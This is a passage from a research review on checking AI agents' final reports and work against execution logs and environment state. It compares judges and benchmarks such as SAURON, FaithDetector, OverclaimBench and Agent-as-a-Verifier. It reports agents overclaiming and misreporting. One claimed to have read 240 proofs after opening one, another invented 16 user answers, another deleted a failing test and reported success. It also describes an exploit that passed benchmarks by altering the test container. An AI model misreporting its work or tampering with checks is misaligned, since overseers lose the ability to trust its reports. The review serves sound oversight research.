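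Autorubric's score of −0.94 is odd because Autorubric couldn't read the state. If the two runs differed only in state, it should have given both the same verdict and scored about zero. Something else in its input must have differed and pushed its verdicts in the wrong direction, so the exact scores for that kind of fault, including Gandalf's, are hard to trust.

SAURON's weak point was the order of events. When the researchers moved a tool call to after the agent's final reply, SAURON scored 0.69, while Autorubric with the trajectory scored a perfect 1.00. A judge that reads the whole record in sequence may be better at checking order than one that looks at a few excerpts.

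### What each part contributes

Sanayei and colleagues also removed parts of SAURON and tested it on 860 verdicts, taken from both sets of runs. The full system had an F1 of 0.96:

| Change | Effect on F1 | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trajectory | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| No checking of claims against their sources | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| No checking of interpretive claims only | −0.03 | 0.66 |
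| A model checks exact claims too | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Whole trajectory in the investigator's prompt | +0.01 | 3.03 |
| A separate investigation for each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63 |

Removing the trajectory did five times as much damage as removing the checks. The difference would be smaller on ordinary work, because 354 of the 860 verdicts came from the doctored runs, where many faults were visible only in the trajectory. On other tasks, the trajectory may add nothing. Dücker and colleagues tested RewardKit, a judge similar to Gandalf, on spreadsheets and presentations that agents had made for investment bankers. Adding the trajectory and some other inputs left its F1 at about 0.88, presumably because most of the evidence was in the files.

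All of the benefit came from checking interpretive claims. A language model rarely misreports a number it has just looked up, but it can easily conclude too much from a passage. Without the checks, SAURON would cost 40% less and still have an F1 of about 0.93. A developer with a fixed budget might do better spending the savings on a stronger model, depending on its price.

None of these tests removed the citation requirement, so they can't show how much it contributes. Even without the checks, the investigator had to cite a source that existed, and the finalizer required evidence for each verdict. The loss of 0.03 therefore measures the effect of checking the citations. That effect is modest, but SAURON was running on a strong model, and weaker investigators may make more claims that need correcting.

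### Do the citations point to the right place?

TRAIL, a benchmark of agent trajectories in which annotators marked 841 errors, provides a partial test of SAURON's citations. For each error that SAURON reported, the researchers took the locations in its verified evidence and compared them with the annotators' locations. The table shows the share of annotated errors that each judge located, and the share for which it also named the right kind of error:

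| Judge, on GPT-5.6 Sol | Research tasks: located | Research tasks: located and named | Coding tasks: located | Coding tasks: located and named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |
| Gandalf | 53% | 25% | 24% | 6% |

SAURON did better than Gandalf on both sets, at almost twice the cost, but it still missed more than half of the error locations in the coding runs. Even when each claim matches its source, a judge can overlook where the run went wrong. The figures count only the annotated errors that SAURON found, so they don't measure how many of its citations were wrong.

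### Over-literal readings and other limits

Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 verdicts on which SAURON and the human annotators disagreed in the first test. Three disagreements were about the evidence. The other 62 came from different interpretations of the criterion, and in 48 cases SAURON applied the stricter one. For example, one criterion required a report to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026. SAURON marked it unmet because the report gave only "May 22".

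Few of the errors favoured the agent. SAURON marked 21 unmet criteria as met, but 14 of these described bad behaviour, so those errors counted against the agent. SAURON wrongly gave the agent credit on six others. One of the six required the report to state debt payments of $2,040, and SAURON accepted two separate payments that added up to that amount. An agent trained on these verdicts would rarely earn credit for work it hadn't done, but it might learn to copy the wording of criteria instead of writing naturally.

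SAURON's developers designed both tests on personal-assistant runs, all from a single agent, Claude Opus 4.8. They made the faults by editing records, so each pair has a known answer, but these faults may not resemble the ways a trained agent would deceive a judge. They also never used SAURON's verdicts as a training reward, so no agent has had the chance to learn what gets past it.

Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text the agent wrote into the environment, such as a support ticket that reads "refund issued", can still mislead the model-based checks. SAURON could cite the ticket correctly and verify its wording, but the verdict will be right only if the investigator also checks the payment record or the finalizer identifies the ticket as the agent's own writing.

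## How is a final report checked against the execution log?

SAURON starts from a rubric and looks for evidence on each criterion. A checker can instead start from the agent's final report, split it into claims and compare each one with the execution log. In a recent test on real coding reports, a model that worked this way found 87% of the false or unsupported claims. The method can't replace judging the task itself, because an agent may report truthfully on work that failed. It also misses problems the agent left out of its report.

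### Four claims and a short log

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the report into single claims. "I fixed the bug and all the tests pass" contains two. Plans, questions and specific admissions, such as "I couldn't test the browser page", drop out.
2. Decide what would prove each claim. A claim about an action, such as "I ran the tests", needs a matching call. A claim about an outcome, such as "all pass", needs the result of a call that checked it. A claim that the agent left a file alone needs a log in which no call changed that file.
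3. Search the log for that evidence, and make sure it concerns the same file, version and conditions as the claim.
4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence.

Suppose a coding agent reports: "I read all 12 files, fixed the bug and ran the tests, and they all pass." Its log has six steps:

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the folder | 12 files |
| 2 | Open nine of the files | Their contents |
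| 3 | Search the folder for "parse_date" | Matching lines from a tenth file |
| 4 | Edit `dates.py` | Saved |
| 5 | Run all the tests | 213 passed, 1 failed |
| 6 | Edit `dates.py` again | Saved |

The four claims work out like this:

| Claim | Evidence in the log | Mark | Settled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 12 files | Text from only ten files | Contradicted | Program |
| Fixed the bug | Two edits, with no test after the second | Without evidence | Model |
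| Ran the tests | The test command at step 5 | Supported | Program |
| All pass | One failure, then an untested edit | Without evidence | Program |

To check the first claim, a program searches the later results for text from each file listed in step 1. If the log records every call but shows no read of a file, the agent never read that file, so the claim is false.

To check the fourth claim, the program should accept only a test run that came after the last edit. If it relied on the failed test at step 5, it would mark the claim as contradicted, even though the agent may have repaired that fault at step 6. If all the tests had passed at step 5, it would have marked the claim as supported, although the second edit could have broken something.

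A program can confirm that the agent edited `dates.py`, but not that the edit fixed the bug. A model has to judge that by reading the request and the new code, and it may be wrong. If the developer names a test that fails because of the bug, a program can check this claim too, by confirming that the test passes after the last edit.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) applied a similar procedure to reports from real coding sessions. Of about 20,600 claims, 63% were about actions, 32% about outcomes and 5% about things the agent had not done. Fixed rules that match file names and commands produced 45% of the verdicts, and a model produced nearly all the rest.

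### Real evidence for the wrong thing

The third step of the procedure is the easiest to get wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work.

In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about was unchanged. A checker that looked only for a merge, a test run and a push would have found all three and missed the mistake. In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The log contained a healthy result, but it was for the previous version of the code.

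These cases overrepresent errors that users noticed, so the 69% may not hold for false claims in general. They still show why a checker needs to compare version numbers and destinations as well as command names.

### How well do models check claims?

Yang and colleagues also built a checker called FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims and compares them with the log, using the types of error found in the first study as a guide. They tested it on reports that human annotators had labelled claim by claim, and compared it with the same model when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims:

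| Checker | Unfaithful claims found | Flagged claims that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |
| Same model, simple request | 60% | 79% |

The published rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims tested were unfaithful. FaithDetector would have missed about 63 of those and raised about 42 false alarms, while the simple request would have missed about 195 and raised about 78.

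Some of the false alarms arose because FaithDetector required too much proof. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command, which normally creates that file, succeeded. The annotators accepted this evidence, but FaithDetector required a later call confirming that the file existed.

FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful claims, and such errors add up over a whole report. If these errors were independent, an honest report with six claims would have a 13% chance of at least one false alarm, which matters if a single flag is enough to deny the agent its reward. The test excluded claims that the annotators couldn't settle from the records, so it doesn't show how the checker handles incomplete logs.

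Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, did far worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had it judge the claims that their rules couldn't settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model judged 67% of the claims to be supported, while the human coder judged only 36% to be. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human found unsupported, and a checker that lenient would let most unfounded claims through. These claims were probably harder than average, though, because the rules had already settled the easy ones.

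Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the task. An agent that fails and says so would get no credit for the task but full credit for its report. They also warn against rewarding only the absence of false claims, because an agent can then score well by claiming very little. This risk grows once the score is used as a training reward.

### Did the agent open every file?

A claim to have read every file is easy to check, and Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench to test such claims. The benchmark has five review tasks: a security audit, a cloud infrastructure review, a check before a software release, a review of mathematical proofs and planning for a team's next work period. Each task has between 100 and 519 files to review and between one and four planted defects. Each proprietary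 model tested could hold all of a task's files in its context window at once.

The researchers tested 12 agents. Eight ran on proprietary models in the developers' own command-line tools, and four ran on open-weight models in Claude Code. Each agent attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code. This gave 1,140 runs. In the instructions, the researchers put no pressure on the agents to lie and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review.

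To measure coverage, a program finds the lines that appear in only one file. It counts a file as touched if at least one of those lines appears in a tool result. Opening, searching or printing a file can count, but seeing its name does not. The program also counts files read by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts. Without their logs, it would wrongly contradict the report of a main agent that had delegated the reading.

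A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the final report and the program's list of touched and untouched files, but not the log. It decides only whether the report discloses the gap, omits it or claims a complete review. The researchers had the judge assess each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of those runs.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs had misleading reports:

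| Coverage and report | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, gap left out | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, full review claimed | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Every model gave a misleading report in at least 59% of its incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but in another 66% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. A checker that looked only for false statements would have rated it the most honest of the 12 models.

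Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. The false claim didn't cause the higher miss rate. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 2% of the time otherwise. The figures also mix tasks of different difficulty.

The runs that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of those runs were on the difficult proof review. A reward based only on defects found would therefore have favoured the runs that made false claims over the honest ones. A coverage check could correct this by withholding credit for review work that an agent falsely claimed, though the honest agents would still have to find more defects to earn a high score.

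The researchers also tested six of the models in 600 runs with subagents forbidden and another 600 with subagents required. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 when subagents were required, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. Misleading reports still fell from about 46% of all runs to 30%, because more agents finished the reading.

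These rates don't apply to agent work in general. The researchers made the tasks large because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. But their measure is lenient. Among runs that touched every file, 18% read less than half of the lines, and none of these counted as overclaiming.

### Claims that something does not exist

An agent may also report that it found nothing, for example that nobody wrote a review of an incident. To check this, a program needs to know where the agent should have looked. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) supplies this in a contract that lists the places to check and the records the agent may use. Software drafts the contract from an observed run, and a person corrects it. A program then scores new runs without a judge.

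GroundEval has three kinds of question. *Silence* questions test whether an agent looked properly before saying that something didn't happen. *Perspective* questions ask what a certain employee could have known on a certain date. *Counterfactual* questions ask whether one event caused another. Each run gets an answer score, which compares the answer with the known truth, and a trajectory score, which measures whether the agent consulted the right evidence. They combine as

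S = (wₐ × answer score + wₜ × trajectory score) × (1 − v)²,

where v is the rate at which the agent broke the access rules. For Silence questions, the weights are 0.3 for the answer and 0.7 for the trajectory.

In one Silence question, an agent was asked whether anyone had created a page involving an employee called Jamie on a certain day. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and confidently answered that there was none. The judges Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5 gave this response 0.9 and 0.85, while GroundEval gave it an answer score of zero.

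That zero came from the known truth, not from the log. The trajectory score was 0.273 because the agent had done some relevant searching, and the combined score was 0.191. The judges saw only the question and the agent's prose, so the comparison doesn't show that a program beats a judge that has the log.

A program can also apply a bad formula consistently. In a Perspective question, an agent opened meeting transcripts that were off limits to the employee's role, and GroundEval counted seven violations. The trajectory score was 0.384 and its weight was 0.6, which gives 0.230 before any penalty. The published final score is also 0.230, so the penalty apparently had no effect.

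### Papers written by agents

Some agents now run experiments and write a paper about them, which is in effect a long final report. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) check such papers against the accompanying code. Their system, ReAgent, turns each claim into a structured record of the method, data, settings and result. It then looks for the matching code and, where possible, reruns the experiment.

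The researchers started with 188 papers and code repositories from one automated research system. They set aside 92, mostly because data or trained models were unavailable, and checked the other 96 by hand:

- In 28 repositories, the code didn't match the paper. The most common problems were a different method from the one described and leaks of test data into training.
- In 33, running the code reproduced the reported numbers.
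- Eight of those 33 also had code that didn't match the paper.

Those last eight would pass a check that only compared numbers. ReAgent caught seven of them by reading the code. In a different case, running the code gave a lower score than the paper reported, but a required model file was actually a web page saved under the wrong name. ReAgent marked the claim "blocked", a label much like "without evidence" in the coding example.

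ReAgent reached the right verdict on both the code and the rerun for 71% of repositories, compared with 35% for the general coding agent Codex using the same model. On the code alone, ReAgent was 78% accurate, only 7 points better than a checker would have scored by approving every repository, since 68 of the 96 had no mismatch. The published rates imply that ReAgent flagged 39 repositories, 16 of them wrongly.

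### How common are false reports in real work?

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study by the research organisation Transluce of about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share, and the rest from Transluce's own work. A judge based on Claude Opus 5 collected each agent's claims and looked for any that the evidence contradicted or that expressed certainty without support. It counted a claim as overselling only if the agent could easily have reported the truth and a reasonable user would have been misled.

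| Sessions | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat (4,788) | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own (3,627) | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Severe cases were either blatant or had serious consequences. In one, a tool for asking the user questions returned an empty answer 16 times. The agent invented all 16 answers and saved them in a file of the user's decisions. In another session, an agent removed a failing test and reported "Integration Tests Converted".

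While Transluce was refining the judge's instructions, a second model argued against each severe verdict. The milder verdicts had no such check, so the 34.7% is less certain than the 1.8%. The two sets of sessions differ in their users and tasks, which may explain much of the gap between them. Most of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, so newer agents may behave differently.

Yang and colleagues checked a sample of 435 reports from SWE-chat by hand and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them, a rate similar to Transluce's. This supports Transluce's judge, although Yang and colleagues counted reports and Transluce counted whole sessions. Both studies used SWE-chat, so their agreement doesn't show that the rate holds elsewhere.

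### What a report leaves out

A report can mislead even if every claim in it is true. In OverclaimBench, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program. The claim was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and the agent never read 85 of the files. A checker that verifies each claim separately would mark this one as supported.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much agents leave out, using 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. They matched each claim in a report to an action in the log and defined omission as

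1 − (actions matched by a claim / all actions in the log).

Across the 5,115 sessions with the necessary records, reports left out 90.6% of actions on average. A model that read only the report could reconstruct little of the log, with an average F1 of 0.20 for the types of action and how often each occurred.

The counting rule accounts for part of this. Each claim could match only one action, so "I edited all 12 files" counted as one edit. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so at most about 7% of the actions could count as reported, however informative the claims were. Few users would want a report that listed every action. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

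The researchers call the reports thin rather than false for two reasons. First, leaving out an action doesn't make the remaining claims untrue. Second, their attempt to measure false claims failed because the model checking them was too lenient. It marked 35% of claims as unsupported, a figure the researchers treat as a minimum and don't base further conclusions on. Even the claims that the human coder rejected weren't necessarily false. For example, one agent wrote "All tests pass" although its log contained no test run, so the claim was unsupported but might have been true.

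Counting actions also can't show whether the missing information mattered. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. A model that read the full record answered 92.7% correctly, while one that read only the agent's reports answered 52.0% correctly. The gap was still 35 percentage points at the end of the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix. In one case, an agent discovered that changing a password could crash the site for some users on their other devices, but never mentioned this in its reports.

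The questions came from the full record, so some gap was inevitable. But the gap was about as large for questions that two models considered relevant to a supervisor's decisions. The most common problem was that the report mentioned something without enough detail to answer the question. Adding the evidence for a missing fact helped, but only mentioning the fact didn't.

To find omissions, a checker has to start with the log. It can list the events a user would need to know about, such as a failed test the agent never fixed, a check it disabled or a required file it never opened, and look for each one in the report. This is straightforward for OverclaimBench, where the task defines which files the agent must read. In ordinary sessions, someone has to decide which events matter. Transluce found omissions harder to catch than false claims because the judge had to check the entire transcript,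 and it was often difficult to prove that an agent had neglected something.

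## When is the log not enough, and what does reading the environment add?

Checking an agent's report against the log works only if the log shows what actually changed. In the calendar case from *Experience Rot*, the service accepted an outdated call but stored no participants. A checker reading only the log would find a matching call with a successful result and mark the agent's claim as supported. It would have to read the event itself to see that the participants were missing.

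A judge that reads the environment state can catch such mistakes, as SAURON did when the log and the state conflicted. On desktop tasks, though, reading the state has mainly helped judges recognise true successes, because good judges that used screenshots already passed few failed runs. Reading the state doesn't help if the judge compares the result with something the agent got wrong. A thorough check can also take longer than the run.

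### Successful calls and wrong records

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a customer who asks an AI agent to request a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty.

ThinkingBox is a set of simulated business systems for studying such failures. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 14 models 20 times on each of its 507 tasks, which range from hotel bookings to insurance claims. A program scored each run by the final database, and 30 of the tasks also had requirements for the agent's final response. The researchers then sorted the failed runs by their main problem:

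| Main problem | Average share of failures | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't recover from a tool error or a failed lookup | 79.9% | The error or failed lookup |
| A change went through but left the wrong result | 10.3% | A successful call |
| The agent's answer was incomplete or contradictory | 7.0% | Varies |
| The agent never attempted a required change | 2.9% | No such call |

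A judge that reads the log carefully could catch most failures in the first and last rows. Those in the second row are harder to catch, because the agent may have updated the wrong record and received a normal confirmation. A judge that knows which record should change could notice the mistake from the details of the call in the log, but a judge that only looks for a successful call would pass the run.

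The models differed greatly in how often they failed this way. These failures made up 27.8% of o3-pro's failed runs (about 22% of all its runs) and 2% of Claude Opus 5's (less than 1% of all its runs). The true figures may be higher because the researchers counted each failed run under only one problem, so a run counted as an unresolved tool error may also have left a wrong record.

### Three ways to read the result

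A correct run of the quiet-room task changes two records. The booking must contain the request, and the support ticket must have the status "solved" and the right resolution. A developer can check for these changes in three ways without relying on the agent's report.

*Comparing snapshots* means saving the state before and after the run and checking what changed. If only one final state is correct, a program can compare the result with it. For the quiet-room task, ThinkingBox computes a hash of the final database and of the correct one. A hash is a short code derived from all the data, and if the two differ, the run fails. This also catches unwanted changes, such as a request added to another customer's booking, but someone has to know the exact correct result in advance. *Agent-Diff* (2026) also grades agents by differences in state, on 224 tasks in scheduling, messaging, file management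 and project management.

*A task-specific check* is a short program that tests chosen parts of the state, for example that the special requests include a quiet room. It can accept several correct results, but it overlooks any unwanted change that its author didn't think to test. Microsoft warns against testing the order of the tool calls, because an agent that opens the support ticket first may do the job just as well. When a ThinkingBox task has several checks, the verdict is

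V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ,

where each c is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it doesn't, so one failed check fails the run.

*Querying the live environment* means giving a judge tools and letting it decide what to open. This works on tasks nobody has written a check for, but the judge may look in the wrong place.

Some requirements leave no record in a database. In the quiet-room task, the agent must also tell the customer that the request is subject to availability. ThinkingBox has a judge read the agent's final response and decide only whether the agent said this.

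### Having models write the checks

Writing a check for every task by hand is slow, so some researchers have models write them. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) used an agent to write programs that read the state of 33 desktop applications, for example through a browser's debugging interface or by opening saved files. These checks agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 runs, while a language-model judge agreed on 95. The judge used the agent's reasoning and actions to decide which screenshots to examine, and small mistakes can be easy to miss in a screenshot, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells.

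Much of this lead came from repairing the checks. The first versions agreed with the humans on only 85.2% of the 120 runs. To find faulty checks, the researchers ran an agent on 450 practice tasks and compared each check's results with a model's verdict. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and faulty checks caused 76 of these disagreements. The system repaired 68 of the 76, which raised agreement with the humans to 94.1%.

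*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had a coding agent write a checking program for each task before it had seen any attempt. The coding agent's instructions give the environment's state priority over the trajectory. If comparing the state before and after the run can settle a requirement, nothing written by the agent being judged can override the result. On one τ²-bench task, a program written without these instructions accepted a run because the conversation contained a date of birth, although the database had no record of an identity check. Veritas's program rejected the same run.

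On 58 τ²-bench tasks, the programs' agreement with the official verdicts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. The same coding agent without Veritas's additions reached 0.56, and the best of the other coding agents reached 0.73. The researchers then removed the additions one at a time:

| Version of Veritas | Kappa on τ²-bench |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.79 |
| Without the evidence instructions, including priority for the state | 0.73 |
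| Without a library of business rules | 0.47 |
| Without general advice on writing checks | 0.25 |

Giving priority to the state therefore accounted for only a small part of the improvement. The business rules mattered more, probably because they cover conduct that the final state may not show, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation before issuing a refund. Without the general advice, the programs rejected many more correct runs. The researchers tested each version only once, on tasks they had also used to develop the system, so the exact differences are uncertain.

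Even the complete version of Veritas was still too strict. On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, its programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Official tests tend to be too lenient and accept wrong solutions.

### How Agent-as-a-Verifier reaches a verdict

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, let language models devise and run checks, but use an ordinary program to compute the verdict. One of their test tasks asks an agent to rank documents by similarity to a query and save the fifth-ranked document to a file. The system would check such a run as follows:

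1. It collects the task, the log, the agent's final answer and the files as the agent left them.
2. A model turns the run into a set of claims and records which claims rely on which others. It does this before any checks, so their results can't influence the claims.
3. Another model writes the acceptance criteria. It reads only the task and a description of the environment before the run, and never the log, the final answer or the finished files. The agent therefore can't lower the standard, for example by suggesting that passing the supplied tests is enough.
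4. A critic looks for a result that would meet the criteria without completing the task, or complete the task without meeting the criteria. If it finds one, the system revises the criteria.
5. For each criterion, one model proposes a test, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the test really settles the question.
6. The program combines the results into a verdict.

Each criterion specifies whether the log is sufficient evidence or whether the evidence must come from the delivered state, which the researchers call the "world". If a criterion concerns the saved file, a log line reporting a successful save can't show whether the criterion is met.

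Each test of a criterion has an outcome z, which can be *holds*, *refuted*, *unavailable* or *failed*. Its evidence has a source b, either *record* or *world*, and a strength ℓ, either *limited* or *conclusive*. The highest verdict follows the rule

v = Verified ⇔ (every z = holds) ∧ (every ℓ = conclusive) ∧ (some b = world).

In other words, every criterion must hold on conclusive evidence, and at least one must rest on the delivered state. Other results lead to lower verdicts:

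| Results of the tests | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All criteria hold, at least one on evidence from the world, but some evidence is limited | Supported |
| Every test that could run succeeded, but at least one was unavailable | Partial |
| All criteria hold, but only on evidence from the log | Unverified |
| At least one test failed to give a valid result, and none refuted a required criterion | Unverified |
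| A test refuted a required criterion | Refuted |

A test that crashes, times out or is rejected in review counts as failed, so missing evidence can never produce a full pass. Under the same rule, a run can still pass if an intermediate claim in the agent's argument is false, as long as the final result meets all the criteria.

### Choosing between five attempts

Sun and colleagues used Agent-as-a-Verifier to choose among five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. They replayed the agents' commands to recreate the final files. The choice mattered on the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed the official tests and others had failed. Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked a successful attempt first on 30 of them, compared with 24 for a scorer that used the same model but read only the transcripts. The transcript-only scorer had trouble telling attempts apart, and gave 139 of the 180 attempts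 at those tasks a score between 0.45 and 0.55.

The advantage is less certain than it looks. If the two methods gave different results on 12 tasks, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time. Sun and colleagues also gave their system credit when any attempt tied for first place was successful, so some of its 30 successes may be tasks where a failed attempt tied with a successful one. The transcript scorer's best published result on the same attempts, with a different model, was about 28 of 36.

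By running new tests, the system found a fault that the official tests missed. In one task, the agent had to write fast code to compute a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector. Its code passed the official correctness tests, which used one random matrix of each size. The system tried 4,083 inputs and found that the code returned a wrong eigenvector for a matrix with extremely large entries.

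### Checks that rely on the agent's own work

Reading the state isn't enough if the verifier compares it with the wrong standard. In two of its six misses, Agent-as-a-Verifier verified a failed attempt because it treated the agent's own output as correct.

In the document-ranking task, for example, the agent had ranked the documents wrongly, and the system checked the saved document against the agent's recorded ranking. The two matched, so the failed attempt received the top verdict. In another task, an agent had to recover a damaged database, and the system based its criteria for the database's contents on the agent's repaired version. The judge that Brown and colleagues described made a similar mistake when it counted the rows in tables that the agent had made for itself.

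A stronger model fixed only one of these errors. It rated the document-ranking attempt as Partial but still verified the faulty database. A reliable check needs a standard that the agent couldn't influence, such as a copy of the damaged database from before the run or a ranking that the checker computes itself.

Official tests can have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The tests ran in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and the benchmarks accepted the test output as valid.

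In two other misses, Agent-as-a-Verifier read the task too literally and each time rejected the only successful attempt. It rejected one, a video-processing program, for using Python's standard `sys` module when the task listed only three other modules. In the last two misses, it couldn't run the decisive tests, one of which required an image-segmentation model that wouldn't run in the testing environment.

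### Testing desktop work

*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge for agents that operate desktop applications. The judge starts with the user's request and the first and last screenshots, and doesn't receive the agent's reasoning or closing message. It first proposes conditions for success. If the user asked the agent to export a presentation to the desktop as `res.png`, the conditions might be that the file exists and shows the right slide.

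For each condition, the judge then chooses a tool. It can run a system command, read a document's contents with a special program, or click through the application. If the result is unclear, it tries another tool. A condition counts as met only when the judge finds explicit evidence for it. The final score is

r = conditions met / all conditions,

and a run passes if r is greater than 0.8. A run that misses one of five conditions therefore fails, but a run that misses one of six passes, even if the missing condition was essential.

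The researchers tested the judge on 321 desktop runs. In 281 of them, the decisive evidence was in a file or a hidden setting. The table compares it with two existing methods that read only screenshots:

| Judge | Failed runs passed | Successful runs passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI, screenshots | 19% | 56% | 67.6% |
| DistRL, screenshots | 6% | 65% | 78.8% |
| Interactive Reward Agent, Qwen3.6 | 10% | 80% | 85.0% |
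| Interactive Reward Agent, GPT-5.5 | 5% | 78% | 86.9% |

DistRL was the most accurate of the four screenshot methods tested. GPT-5.5 was 78.5% accurate when it saw only the first and last screenshots, so the gain to 86.9% came from the tools and the procedure rather than from a better model.

The Interactive Reward Agent barely reduced false passes compared with DistRL, but it mainly did better at recognising successful runs. In one such run, an agent had updated a spreadsheet from the command line, but the open window still showed the old values. A screenshot judge marked the run as failed, while the Interactive Reward Agent read the file and passed it. The screenshot judges had not read any false claims from the agent, so we can't tell from this test how much access to the environment's state would help a judge misled by such claims.

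Qwen3.6 recognised far fewer successes when it could use only the graphical interface and had no list of conditions than when it judged from screenshots alone. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model treated its own failure to find evidence as a sign that the agent had failed. With the full procedure and tools, it did better than with screenshots. The remaining errors mostly came from badly chosen conditions. Some were too literal, and others omitted a requirement that a setting should survive a restart.

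Inspection can also change the evidence. The official scripts counted 171 runs as successful after the screenshot judges had read them, but only 152 after the GPT-5.5 version had finished its checks. The researchers warn that an interactive judge may alter the environment, although replaying a run can also produce a slightly different result. They ran the scripts after each inspection, so a judge that accidentally damaged successful work and then failed the run would be scored as correct. A developer can at least protect the agent's work by having the judge inspect a copy.

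In a second test, human reviewers labelled 100 runs on newly generated tasks. The judge passed 23 of the 29 successes and none of the 71 failures. Its true false positive rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 5%.

### What inspection adds to a record

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, compared an evaluator that could make new inspections with one that could read only the existing record. In both versions, an agent made six attempts at a task over three rounds. The evaluator helped choose the best attempt, and its findings guided changes to the agent's instructions. The final choices scored as follows:

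| Tasks | With inspection | Without inspection |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, workflows in business applications | 37.0% | 34.3% |
| τ³ Banking, customer service | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| GDPval, professional documents | 82.4% | 80.5% |

The scores typically varied by about two points between repeated experiments, so each difference is weak evidence on its own, but all three are in the same direction. They don't measure the evaluator's accuracy alone, because its findings also affected the later attempts.

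In one marketing task, inspection exposed a false claim of failure. The contact sheet the agent needed seemed unavailable, but the evaluator found an operation that retrieved it. The agent received this method as an instruction and completed the task.

The evaluator could still misunderstand what it found. In a finance task, it mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failed attempt.

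### Limits of inspection

A judge can't inspect every outcome. An agent may change a record on a server that the judge can't access, or start a process that finishes the next day. Lin and colleagues also point to irreversible actions and to environments that nobody can reset for another attempt. The judge must then rely on the log or decline to confirm the result. If a developer treats unconfirmed runs as failures, the agent loses credit for some successful work. Treating those runs as passes can let false claims earn credit again.

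Other tasks depend on appearance or quality. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks from their benchmark because each had at least one requirement that code couldn't reliably check. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right boxes. Similarly, a program can check that a written report exists and contains the right totals, but someone still has to judge whether its argument is convincing.

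Inspecting the environment also uses more tokens. With GPT-5.5, the Interactive Reward Agent used a median of 14,900 tokens per run, compared with about 3,000 for a judge that saw only two screenshots. A few difficult runs raised the agent's average to 59,500.

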